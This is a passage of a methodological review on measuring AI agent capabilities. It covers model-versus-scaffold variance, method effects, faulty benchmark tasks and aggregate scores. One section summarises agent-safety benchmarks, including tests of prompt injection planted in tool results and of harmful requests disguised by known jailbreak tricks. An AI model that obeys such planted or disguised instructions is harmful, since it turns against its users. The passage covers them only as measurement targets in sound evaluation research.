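Tool-use scores, too, can depend on how the scaffold reads the model's output. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that some models write their tool calls as text, which the scaffold has to interpret. If a model adds a stray comma, a strict scaffold records a failed call, while a lenient one ignores the comma. Planning scores can also depend on the scaffold's instructions. The prompt in smolagents, a general-purpose scaffold, runs to about 2,000 words and includes a procedure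 for making and revising a plan. The prompt for the function-calling benchmark BFCL has about 200 words, which only specify the output format.

### Why each model needs several scaffolds

Suppose model A scores 60% in scaffold X and model B scores 42% in scaffold Y. The 18-point gap could come from the models, the scaffolds or both. If A also scores 50% in Y and B scores 52% in X, then A leads by 8 points in either scaffold and X adds 10 points to either model, which together account for the gap. If B had scored only 45% in X, the scaffold would add 10 points to A but 3 to B, so part of the score would depend on the particular pairing of model and scaffold.

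Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applies this reasoning to public leaderboards. In Bulut's item response model, an agent's ability is θ = μ + γ + δ, where μ is the effect of the model, γ the effect of the scaffold and δ the effect specific to the pair. The model's share is the variance of μ divided by the sum of the variances of all three effects. This share also equals the expected correlation between the abilities of two agents that use the same model in different scaffolds, so if the share is 80%, their abilities should correlate at 0.8.

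| Leaderboard | Submissions | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed part | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed part | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The top row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, their results can be used to estimate only the sum of their effects. The statistical model divides this sum in proportion to the estimated variances, so it attributes 53% of such an agent's lead over the average to the language model and 38% to the scaffold, whatever the true cause. Bulut's simulations recovered the variances fairly well, but they covered at least 30% of the possible model-scaffold pairs, while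 the full leaderboard covers about 2%.

Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the crossed part of the leaderboard, where every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. This left only 10 models and 10 scaffolds, so the uncertainty is large, with intervals of 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the model-scaffold pair.

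The model's share rises from 53% for all submissions to 81% in the crossed part mainly because the variance between models is larger there, at an estimated 5.11 compared with 1.66. The estimated variance between scaffolds falls only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the models in the crossed part varied by only 1.66, the same scaffold differences would make up 30% of the total variance.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer-terminal tasks, provides better evidence because more than half of its models appear in several scaffolds and most submissions include five attempts at each task. Across all submissions, the intervals for each share are narrower: 82% to 93% for the model, 4% to 14% for the scaffold and 2% to 6% for the pair. Bulut also estimated each model's effect using only results from other scaffolds, then compared it with the model's ability in the scaffold Terminus-2. The correlation was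 0.95 across the 25 models with both estimates.

These shares still describe leaderboards with a wide range of models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ran three leading models in three configurations of one scaffold on long coding tasks. Changing the model within a configuration moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points, and the variance between configurations was 7.8 times the variance between models. The two results are compatible because the scaffold can matter more when choosing among three similar models and much less when comparing a leading model with one from two years earlier. Harbor's ratio of model to scaffold differences depended on the sample in the same way.

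### Whether the two effects add up

If δ were always zero, benchmark maintainers could estimate each scaffold's effect once and subtract it from every score obtained with that scaffold. Two studies of SWE-bench Verified submissions have conflicting findings on whether this would work.

*Agent psychometrics* concludes that model and scaffold abilities add up without interactions. It compared several ways of combining them by how often a successful attempt received a higher predicted probability of success than a failed one. Adding the abilities gave 0.939, while using only the higher or only the lower of the two gave 0.937. Because ignoring one ability barely changes the result, this measure is unlikely to detect modest interactions. It mostly reflects how well the predictions separate hard tasks from easy ones. Bulut found that task difficulty alone gives 0.92 within a single submission.

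A stronger check in *Agent psychometrics* compares the additive model with one that gives every agent its own ability. The additive model lost only 0.001 on SWE-bench Verified and nothing detectable on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But 46 of the 72 scaffolds in the paper's combined data from four benchmarks occur only once. The additive model cannot fail on those, because it can assign each scaffold whatever ability makes the sum right. The paper also warns that additivity may break down as developers train models for particular scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which models trained on one scaffold's runs lost as much as 29 points in another.

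Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, reach the opposite conclusion. They examined nine cases where the leaderboard has results for two models in the same two scaffolds, and tested whether the gap between the scaffolds was the same for both models. The gap differed significantly in six of the nine after correction for multiple tests. In the clearest example, Agentless beat a scaffold from the software company EPAM by 12 or 13 points with GPT-4o but trailed it slightly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a fixed correction for the scaffold could not account for both results.

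However, the reversal may depend on the version of EPAM's scaffold. EPAM submitted results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, resolving 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, and Liu and colleagues averaged them. If they had used only the weakest result, Agentless would have led with both models.

Their significance tests also account for the choice of tasks but not for differences between repeated submissions of the same model and scaffold. In the five cases with repeated submissions, the median gap between the best and worst result was 27 tasks. If that is typical, an interaction calculated from four single submissions would have a standard deviation of roughly 55 tasks even with no real interaction. The Agentless reversal is 75.5 tasks, and another significant interaction is 44. The tests show that these particular submissions depart from additivity, but not that the scaffolds suit different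 models.

Some interactions between model and scaffold also depend on the scale used to measure performance. Liu and colleagues count tasks, while *Agent psychometrics* and Bulut use log-odds, as the Harbor analysis does. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran the same models in three scaffolds. Kimi K3 scored from 96.0% to 97.7% and Inkling from 84.1% to 91.6%. In percentage points, Inkling appears over four times as sensitive to its scaffold. In log-odds, the ranges are fairly close, at 0.57 for Kimi K3 and 0.72 for Inkling. A reversal like the Agentless one remains on either scale.

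Bulut reconciles the two studies by separating whether models and scaffolds interact from how large the interaction is. Removing the model-scaffold interaction makes the fit significantly worse on both leaderboards, so the effects of model and scaffold are not strictly additive, as Liu and colleagues argue. But the interaction accounts for only 4% to 5% of the variance where models and scaffolds cross. When the same two models appeared in the same two scaffolds, their order reversed in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps.

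Even a 5% share can matter to someone choosing an agent. In the crossed part of SWE-bench Verified, the pair effect has a standard deviation of 0.56, so a pairing one standard deviation better than average would raise an agent's chance of passing a task from 50% to 64%.

The additive approximation also predicts the scores of new model-scaffold pairs reasonably well, though mostly from the model's effect. Bulut used it to predict scores for SWE-bench Verified submissions whose model and scaffold had each appeared elsewhere, with an average error of 7.4 points. Using the average score of the same model's other submissions gave an error of 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, including the scaffold reduced the error slightly, from 4.9 points to 4.1.

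It is unclear how much of the pair effect is interaction. Bulut acknowledges that the effect also includes luck and unrecorded differences, such as scaffold versions and the number of attempts allowed. Faulty records can also inflate it. Two submissions had files that contradicted their reported scores (one marked every task as failed), and including them would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67. These problems make the interaction look larger than it is. It could look smaller than it is if teams submit only well-matched pairs, because the leaderboard would then lack the bad matches.

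### The scaffold's share depends on the task

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) chose the pairs of model and scaffold themselves, which researchers can't do with leaderboard data. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. They then divided the variance of the average scores separately for four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Repeated runs |
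|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations with tools | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Multi-step data work, labelled "planning" | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Hospital administration in a browser | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |

The scaffold's share is about five times larger for long histories than for calculations, even though the models and scaffolds are the same. The planning row is mostly uninformative because agents completed few planning tasks, which leaves luck accounting for 40% of the variance. By a standard calculation, that much luck alone would produce an apparent interaction of about 13%, so the observed 14% is no evidence that some scaffolds help particular models plan.

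The labels also don't show which skill a scaffold affects. On calculations and long histories, the scaffolds differed mainly in how often a run ended with an answer. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its accuracy usually varied by only 2 to 6 points, while answer rates varied by up to 54. One scaffold, ZeroClaw, has an optional reminder for agents that have not written their answer to the required file. Turning it on raised one model's score on the long histories from 42% to 51%, a gain that a reader could easily mistake for better memory.

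Wang and colleagues then built a simple scaffold with parts they could switch off. Without its planning tool, GPT-OSS-120B's success on browser tasks fell by 18 points, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's didn't change. When they hid the other tools behind a search function, Qwen found the right tools but called them directly instead of through the required command, and the scaffold rejected at least one call in 95 of 96 calculation runs. Qwen's average score on these tasks stayed at 10%, but a tool-use score that counted rejected calls against the model would have fallen sharply.

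The scaffold can affect how often an agent asks for clarification more than the model does. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran every combination of five models and four scaffolds on tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions. The share of runs in which the agent asked a question had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across scaffolds and 3.9 across models. Success varied less across scaffolds than across models, with standard deviations of about 2.2 and 4.2 points, calculated from the published averages. The difference in asking between scaffolds comes mainly from NullClaw, whose agents asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three.

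### How a scaffold can create a recovery factor

A scaffold can even account for all the variance in a sub-score while having little effect on success. In the earlier example with planning as a gate, recovery accounted for less than 1% of the variance in success rates. Suppose all the differences in recovery came from the scaffolds' retry loops, and all the differences in planning and tool use came from the models. The scaffold would then account for less than 1% of the variance in success but all of the variance in recovery. The scaffold's share of a recovery score could therefore be much larger than the 8% and 14% on the leaderboards.

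Differences between scaffolds can produce a factor. Suppose a battery has two recovery scores, and differences in retry loops account for 36% of the variance in each. The remaining variance is specific to each score, so none of it comes from a general recovery ability in the models. Across agents, the two scores would correlate at 0.36, and a factor model would give each a loading of 0.6 on a recovery factor. The factor would reappear if the same agents were tested on new tasks, but it would disappear if every model ran in the same scaffold.

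Scaffolds can also make separate abilities look like one. A scaffold that keeps useful information in view may improve planning, tool use and recovery together, adding to the correlations among them. Using the same scaffold for every model removes both effects, but the results then apply only to that scaffold. If it automatically retries every failed call, models may have few chances to recover by themselves.

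An analyst who has crossed models with scaffolds can separate the sources. For a set of sub-scores, Bulut's three variances become three tables of variances and covariances, and the total is

Σ = Σ(model) + Σ(scaffold) + Σ(pair) + Σ(noise)

The diagonal of each table gives the variance that source contributes to each sub-score. The other entries show which sub-scores rise and fall together because of it. A factor analysis of Σ(model) would test whether planning, tool use and recovery are separate abilities of language models. A recovery factor that appeared only in Σ(scaffold) would reflect retry loops and similar scaffold features.

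None of these studies produced such tables for planning, tool use and recovery. Bulut, *Agent psychometrics* and Liu and colleagues all start from pass-or-fail results for each task. Wang and colleagues split the variance by kind of task, and each kind may require all three skills. Corral's estimate of the scaffold's share is also for overall success.

### Splitting the variance of each sub-score

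A study of this kind would need planning, tool-use and recovery scores for every combination of model and scaffold, on the same tasks and with the same injected faults. It would also need repeated runs, because with one run per combination an analyst can't separate luck from an interaction between model and scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks, but luck alone could move a score by 13.

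The number of scaffolds is a harder limit. Even with perfect measurement, a variance estimated from k scaffolds has a standard error of about √(2/(k − 1)) times the variance itself, or 100% of the variance with three scaffolds and 47% with ten. The direct test described earlier uses only two or three scaffolds, so it would reveal little about how much scaffolds in general affect each sub-score.

Changing one part of a scaffold at a time avoids estimating that variance. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, suggests comparisons such as identical tools with different control loops. For the three sub-scores, it would be useful to vary whether the scaffold retries automatically, whether it includes a planning tool, and whether it parses tool calls strictly or leniently. Two settings for each give eight versions of one scaffold. Testing 20 models in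 all eight, on 100 tasks with three attempts each, would take 48,000 runs. That would cost around $50,000 at about a dollar per run, which is roughly the average in Harbor's experiment.

Twenty models would be too few to separate strongly correlated abilities, but enough to test whether a retry loop changes recovery scores much more than planning scores, and whether it changes which models recover best. The recorded runs should also show whether the model or the scaffold made each repair. If the scaffold repeats a failed call before the error reaches the model, the repair should count towards the agent's recovery score but not the model's.

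A pilot study could help divide the budget between tasks, scaffolds and repeats. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each source of variation and then predicts how reliable a larger study would be. More tasks reduce the error from the choice of tasks, but they can't remove the effect of a scaffold that suits one model. Given the pair effect in the crossed part of SWE-bench Verified, a model's ability measured in one scaffold would typically be off by 0.56, however many tasks it attempted. Averaging over four scaffolds would halve that error.

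## How shared test methods and faulty tasks distort the correlations

Even when every model runs in the same scaffold, two scores can correlate because they come from the same kind of test. If one language model grades both planning and recovery, for example, agents that write confidently may get higher marks for both. Psychologists' standard way to detect this is to measure each of several traits with several methods and compare the correlations, as Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*.

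### Two abilities, each measured in two ways

Campbell and Fiske call every test a "trait-method unit" because its score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method used. Separating the two takes at least two traits and two methods. For agents, the traits could be planning and recovery. One method could be an isolated test, in which the agent chooses its next action based on a supplied record. The other could be human labeling of live runs. The matrix below uses made-up numbers.

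| | Planning, isolated | Recovery, isolated | Planning, live | Recovery, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, isolated | (0.85) | | | |
| Recovery, isolated | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Planning, live | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Recovery, live | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a score agrees with a repeat of the same test. The two correlations of 0.50 are between different measures of the same ability. They are well above zero, as convergent validity requires. Discriminant validity also requires them to exceed the 0.25s, which are between scores that share neither ability nor method, and they do.

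Correlations between measures of the same ability taken by different methods should also exceed the 0.60 correlations between different abilities measured in the same way, but they don't. An agent's isolated planning score predicts its isolated recovery score better than it predicts its planning in live runs. This pattern reveals a method effect, whose size Campbell and Fiske gauge by comparing the correlation between planning and recovery within a method (0.60) with the correlation across methods (0.25). I built the example so that the method accounts for 35% of the variance in each score, which equals the difference between those correlations.

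Campbell and Fiske add that the traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods are used. Checking this requires at least three traits, which is one reason to include tool use in a real study.

A factor analysis of these four scores would be misleading. The first component averages all four. The second contrasts isolated tests with live runs and has a variance of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the contrast between planning and recovery. An analyst who kept two factors would therefore find one for each test method, and might call them "knowledge" and "execution".

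An analyst with only one method would see the 0.60 but couldn't tell how much of it came from the method. ParaRecover's scores have this problem because one language model marks 13 of its 15 criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how much one mark influences another, known as a halo effect, when such judges score several traits of the same essay. Across 12 judges, the leftover correlation between traits averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, it ranged from about zero to 0.26, depending on the essays. The result suggests that both people and models can make separate sub-scores look more alike than they are, although the study used essays rather than agent runs.

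### When the two methods disagree

An agent can improve on isolated steps and still fail in live runs. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) trained models on customer-support conversations. Given a correct history, the trained models predicted the next action better than the untrained versions in all four comparisons. But when they had to continue from their own earlier steps, no model completed any workflow that required tools. The live test accepted only the reference tool calls, so it may have rejected some good solutions. Because every model scored zero, the results can't show how strongly scores from the two methods correlate.

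Campbell and Fiske list several explanations for why two tests of the same trait might fail to converge. One or both tests may be poor, or the supposed trait may not be a single thing. The last explanation is a serious possibility for recovery, because an agent's response depends so much on the type of error and the format of the message.

A method effect may also be part of what someone wants to measure. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) scores tool calls both with a clean history and with the agent's own history, and uses the gap to measure how much early mistakes harm later calls. That gap is a nuisance to someone studying the ability to write a correct call, but important to a company deploying the agent. Campbell and Fiske accept that the line between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose.

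*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod matrix for language models in which the methods include paraphrasing the question, translating it and asking the model to adopt a persona. By Campbell and Fiske's definitions, agreement between scores on two paraphrases is closer to reliability than to validity, because validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible.

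Raw correlations also mix method effects with measurement error. If the live labels were noisy, the correlations between methods would fall, and the method effect in the isolated tests would look larger than it was. A model with one factor for each trait and each method is meant to separate these influences, but Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that such models often fail to produce a usable solution, even on simulated data designed to suit them.

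They instead recommend taking several scores for each combination of trait and method, removing the error with a factor model, and then testing whether the corrected correlations differ as Campbell and Fiske require. For the small matrix above, researchers could split each combination's tasks into three sets, giving 12 scores. But Marsh and colleagues demonstrated the approach on data from 18,047 people, and agent researchers rarely have more than a few dozen independent models.

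### When format matters more than subject

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 families. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 test safety concepts such as bias and refusing harmful requests. Existing benchmarks don't pair every concept with every method, so Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and compared the resulting model rankings. They left out four benchmarks on which the leading models' scores barely differed from the typical model's, and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

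The capability labels did little to distinguish the benchmarks. Except for summarisation, benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed as strongly as benchmarks for the same one. Desai and colleagues then used item response models to predict individual answers, and checked whether predictions improved when each benchmark in a pair had its own ability estimate. They measured the chance that a correct answer receives a higher prediction than a wrong one. Separate estimates raised this chance by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. Two reasoning benchmarks were therefore slightly less alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

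As in the tests of whether model and scaffold effects add up, this measure can miss modest differences. It did detect a large difference between refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), where using separate estimates improved the measure by 0.062. That doesn't establish two traits, because models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other, and a single tendency towards caution could produce this pattern.

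Desai and colleagues also didn't remove the effect of general ability. The open models in their study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, which would make most capability benchmarks correlate whatever they test. The findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024, but that check doesn't control for model size.

Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format was more strongly associated with the correlation between two benchmarks (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept was (0.138). The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers marked by a language model. When the benchmarks were grouped only by whether a language model marked them, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero.

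The last result may exaggerate the role of format. If most of the benchmarks graded by a language model are refusal tests, the format coefficient will also reflect the difference between refusal and the two capabilities. Individual cases are more convincing. A multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with the free-answer refusal tests. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark also agreed more closely than did two gender-bias scores from different benchmarks.

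A benchmark can also measure something other than what its label suggests. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and must decide which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

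All 56 benchmarks are single-turn, so the model answers once without working through a task. Applying these results to agents is an inference, but a plausible one, because some agent benchmarks use a language model as the judge and others don't. A table of agent scores could contain a factor for the benchmarks marked by a language model, which a reader might mistake for an ability.

### Agent-safety scores without a general factor

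Factor methods don't produce a general factor from every set of benchmarks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in recorded runs. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions planted in tool results, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it carries out. Each model also took two knowledge tests, for five scores in total. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and parallel analysis of the models' ranks kept no factor.

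The finding of no factor depends partly on the use of ranks and on the small sample. The first component explained 40.8% of the variance in ranks, an eigenvalue of 2.04, just below the cutoff of 2.18. On the original scores it explained 48.7%, an eigenvalue of about 2.4, which would exceed the cutoff. With 18 models, parallel analysis would tend to miss a real general factor if it made the five scores correlate with one another at less than about 0.3.

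Even the larger component isn't a general factor, because AgentHarm loads on it with the opposite sign from the other four scores. AgentHarm and InjecAgent correlated at −0.33, and AgentHarm and R-Judge at 0.02. Measurement noise is an unlikely explanation, since all three scores were highly consistent between halves of their items. One reason may be that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on the science test GPQA, had the highest AgentHarm safety score.

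The scoring rule also changed the correlations, even when the answers stayed the same. A table could reasonably report either of two measures as the R-Judge score. Overall accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe runs, correlated at 0.71 with the knowledge test MMLU, but the share of safe runs that a model correctly recognised as safe correlated with it at only 0.16.

Wang and colleagues did find convergence between two tests of similar behaviour. After they adjusted for knowledge, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by known tricks. Both tests use graders from OpenAI, but the correlation fell only to 0.67 when a Gemini judge's refusal ratings replaced the AgentHarm score, so a shared grader probably explains little of it.

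These benchmarks mostly test what a model is willing to do or can be tricked into doing, so their weak correlations don't suggest that planning and recovery scores would also be weakly correlated. Correlations from small samples can also be misleading. R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared when the sample grew to 18.

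### How common faulty tasks are

Correlations also depend on whether the tasks work. After running their 54 benchmarks, Shi and colleagues looked for hard tasks worth keeping, starting with 1,311 that leading agents had passed in at most a third of 18 attempts. A language model screened these, and people reviewed the 307 that remained. The reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

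In four tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark for digital assistants, the simulated events that the grading program was waiting for never happened, so every agent ran out of time. In a task from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, the tests required exact identifiers and log messages that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail because it used different wording.

A third is too high an estimate for benchmarks in general, because selecting hard tasks also tends to select impossible ones. But audits that didn't select for difficulty also found many faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an AI agent checking 168 benchmarks found critical problems in more than 25.7% of tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 15.3% of the "fail" verdicts it examined were wrong (95% interval 10.4%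 to 22.0%).

Faults can also make marking too lenient or inconsistent. *Veritas* (2026) removed one part of the reference solution in each of 106 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, and the incomplete solutions still received full marks in 36 of them. The language model that marks the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas gave different verdicts on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

### When faults hide a factor and when they create one

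The effect of faulty tasks on correlations depends on which agents they harm. Suppose agents' true success rates on each of two benchmarks average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 30% of the tasks in each benchmark are faulty. The table shows the correlation an analyst would observe, ignoring chance variation.

| Who fails the faulty tasks | Observed, if the true correlation is 0 | Observed, if the true correlation is 0.8 |
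|---|---|---|
| Every agent | 0 | 0.80 |
| A random half of the agents, drawn separately for each benchmark | 0 | 0.37 |
| The same half of the agents on both benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.90 |

GAIA2 contains tasks that every agent fails. These tasks lower all the success rates by the same proportion, so they do not change the correlations. But they leave fewer tasks for comparing agents, so chance has a larger effect on the results from the rest.

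Faults weaken correlations when they lower different agents' scores on different benchmarks. The audit of computer-use benchmarks found possible examples. WebArena's marking program rejected acceptable answers, while AssistantBench's tasks relied on live websites that had changed or blocked automated visitors. An agent with an unusual answer style would score lower on WebArena but not necessarily on AssistantBench.

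Random grading errors also weaken correlations, so two benchmarks that measure the same ability could appear to measure different ones. Suppose each benchmark has 100 tasks, and agents' true success rates on each average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If those true rates correlate at 0.8 across the two benchmarks, chance alone would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.64. If 15% of the verdicts were also wrong at random, it would fall to about 0.53.

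A false factor appears when the same irrelevant habit lowers agents' scores on many benchmarks. In the last row of the table, the habit might be adding a sentence of explanation to an answer that should contain only a number. If six benchmarks tested six unrelated abilities but all penalized this habit, their scores would correlate at 0.52 and the first component would explain 60% of the variance. Parallel analysis would retain that component, and testing more agents would make it look more certain.

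We don't know how much of the general component in real agent scores comes from such faults. In the audit of 168 benchmarks, removing the faulty tasks changed the rankings of models, which suggests that the faults didn't affect every model equally, though removing any large set of tasks would change some close rankings by chance. Researchers could test the effect directly by repairing or removing the faulty tasks, refitting the factor model, and comparing the result with a refit after removing the same number of sound tasks at random.

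### What coding benchmarks leave unstated

Sound tasks can produce the same distortion if they share a demand unrelated to the intended ability. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined nine benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present recent models. Of the eight with enough documentation, only two had an explicit statement of what they were meant to measure. For the other six, Berndt and colleagues had to infer this from the tasks, with labels such as "bug fixing capability". A pass rate was a main result for seven of the eight.

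Researchers can't decide which influences on a score are irrelevant until they state the construct it is meant to measure. Suppose an agent does badly on several benchmarks because it writes poor Rust. Its low scores are fair if the benchmarks measure software engineering across programming languages. But if someone uses the same scores to study planning, skill in Rust is an irrelevant influence that could make the benchmarks correlate.

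An analyst could check for this by calculating the correlations separately for each programming language, or for tasks of similar difficulty. Berndt and colleagues could examine the task data of seven benchmarks, but only four recorded each task's language and only two recorded its difficulty. Berndt and colleagues didn't check whether the benchmark builders had validated their scores in other ways, and they don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid. They plan to study the factor structure of agents' coding abilities next.

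## What an aggregate agent score tells a user and what sub-scores add

When benchmark builders don't say what a total score is meant to measure, users can read it as an estimate of one underlying ability or as an index, meaning a weighted sum of results that someone has decided to count. The two readings need different evidence, and sub-scores could add different information under each.

### An ability or an index

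An aggregate agent score can be useful without a general factor. A consumer price index, for example, weights the prices of rent, food and transport by how much households spend on each, and it would be useful even if those prices never rose together. A company could build an agent index the same way, with weights of 60% for bug fixes, 30% for spreadsheets and 10% for web research to match how it would use the agent. It would have to defend the weights and show that each score predicts performance on the corresponding work.

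If a total is meant to measure one ability, its parts must correlate. Replacing one benchmark with another of similar quality should also leave the results roughly the same, whereas in an index it changes what the total means. Treating the total as a measure of one ability also requires ruling out other reasons the scores rise together, such as release date, a shared scaffold or a shared marking method.

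The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to measure an ability, although it is called an index. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test and says it should capture a broad capability useful across many tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the statistical model behind it. A language model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the steepness of the curve. This is an item response model with whole benchmarks in place of tasks. The weights come from the fitted curves and are not set by hand.

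Ho and colleagues fitted a single-ability model to 1,324 scores from 179 language models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81. Separate abilities that improved together over the years would fit nearly as well, so this is weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems. The capability estimates also predicted the length of task a model can complete, which was not among the benchmarks, with an R² of 0.85. Individual benchmarks predicted it with a median R² of 0.62. So the total is a good summary, whether it reflects one ability or several.

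Ho and colleagues don't believe that one number fully captures capability, and say they used one mainly for simplicity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability estimate predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its field, and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

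The choice of weights often matters less than people expect. In the invented battery of two planning, two tool-use and two recovery scores, doubling the weight on planning gives a total that correlates with the equally weighted one at 0.99 if the correlation between abilities (φ) is 0.9, and at 0.98 if φ is 0.5. Different weights would mainly reorder agents whose totals are close or whose skills are very uneven.

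### How much of a total is general

Omega hierarchical (ωₕ) is the share of a total's variance that comes from the general factor. For a simple sum of standardised scores, it is

ωₕ = (sum of the general-factor loadings)² / variance of the total

In the battery with φ at 0.9, each of the six scores has a general loading of 0.759. The loadings add up to 4.55, and the square of that sum, 20.7, is the variance in the total score due to the general factor. The total score's variance is 23.7, so ωₕ is about 0.88. The specific abilities account for another 3% of the variance, and the remaining 9% is unique to single scores. With φ at 0.5, ωₕ is 0.66 and the specific abilities account for 22%.

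The square root of ωₕ is the correlation between the total and the general factor. It is 0.94 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. The two totals differ much less in reliability, at 0.91 and 0.88 if everything unique to a score counts as error. Both totals would therefore change little if the test were repeated, but the second is a considerably worse measure of general ability.

Some researchers treat an ωₕ of at least 0.80 as a sign that a total score is interpretable. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory in Patients*, which examines a questionnaire for people with heart disease, treats this threshold as a rule of thumb and combines it with another, that the general factor should explain at least 70% of the shared variance.

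The second condition matters because ωₕ rises with the number of scores. If a benchmark had 50 tasks, a general factor explained only 9% of the variance in each, and the tasks shared nothing else, their total would have an ωₕ of 0.83. Task-specific differences would account for most of the variance in each task, but they would largely cancel out in the sum.

A high ωₕ also doesn't show what the general factor is. ωₕ was 0.94 for the 12 language-model tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The total of the five skills in the earlier example would have an ωₕ of 0.95, even though the skills are unrelated within each of the two generations of models, because the newer generation is 4 standard deviations better at all of them. A user could tell old models from new ones with great confidence from that total, but would learn little from it about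 two models of the same generation.

### When a sub-score is worth reporting

Suppose a user wants to know an agent's true planning score, meaning the average it would get over endless repeats of the test. The obvious estimate is the planning score from the one test it took. But the total might be a better guide, because it draws on many more tasks. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed choosing between such estimates by the size of their errors. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, explain the resulting rule, which is to report a sub-score only if

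reliability of the sub-score > reliability of the total × (true correlation)²

The true correlation is the correlation between the sub-score and the total after removing measurement error. The left side is the share of variance in true planning scores that the observed planning score explains, and the right side is the share that the total explains.

Suppose a planning sub-score has a reliability of 0.70, so it explains 70% of the variance in true planning scores, and the total has a reliability of 0.95. If the true planning and total scores correlate at 0.95, the total explains 86% of that variance (0.95² × 0.95). The total is then a better guide to planning than the planning score, so there is no reason to report the planning score. If the correlation is 0.80, the total explains only 61%, and the planning score is worth reporting. The break-even correlation is about 0.86.

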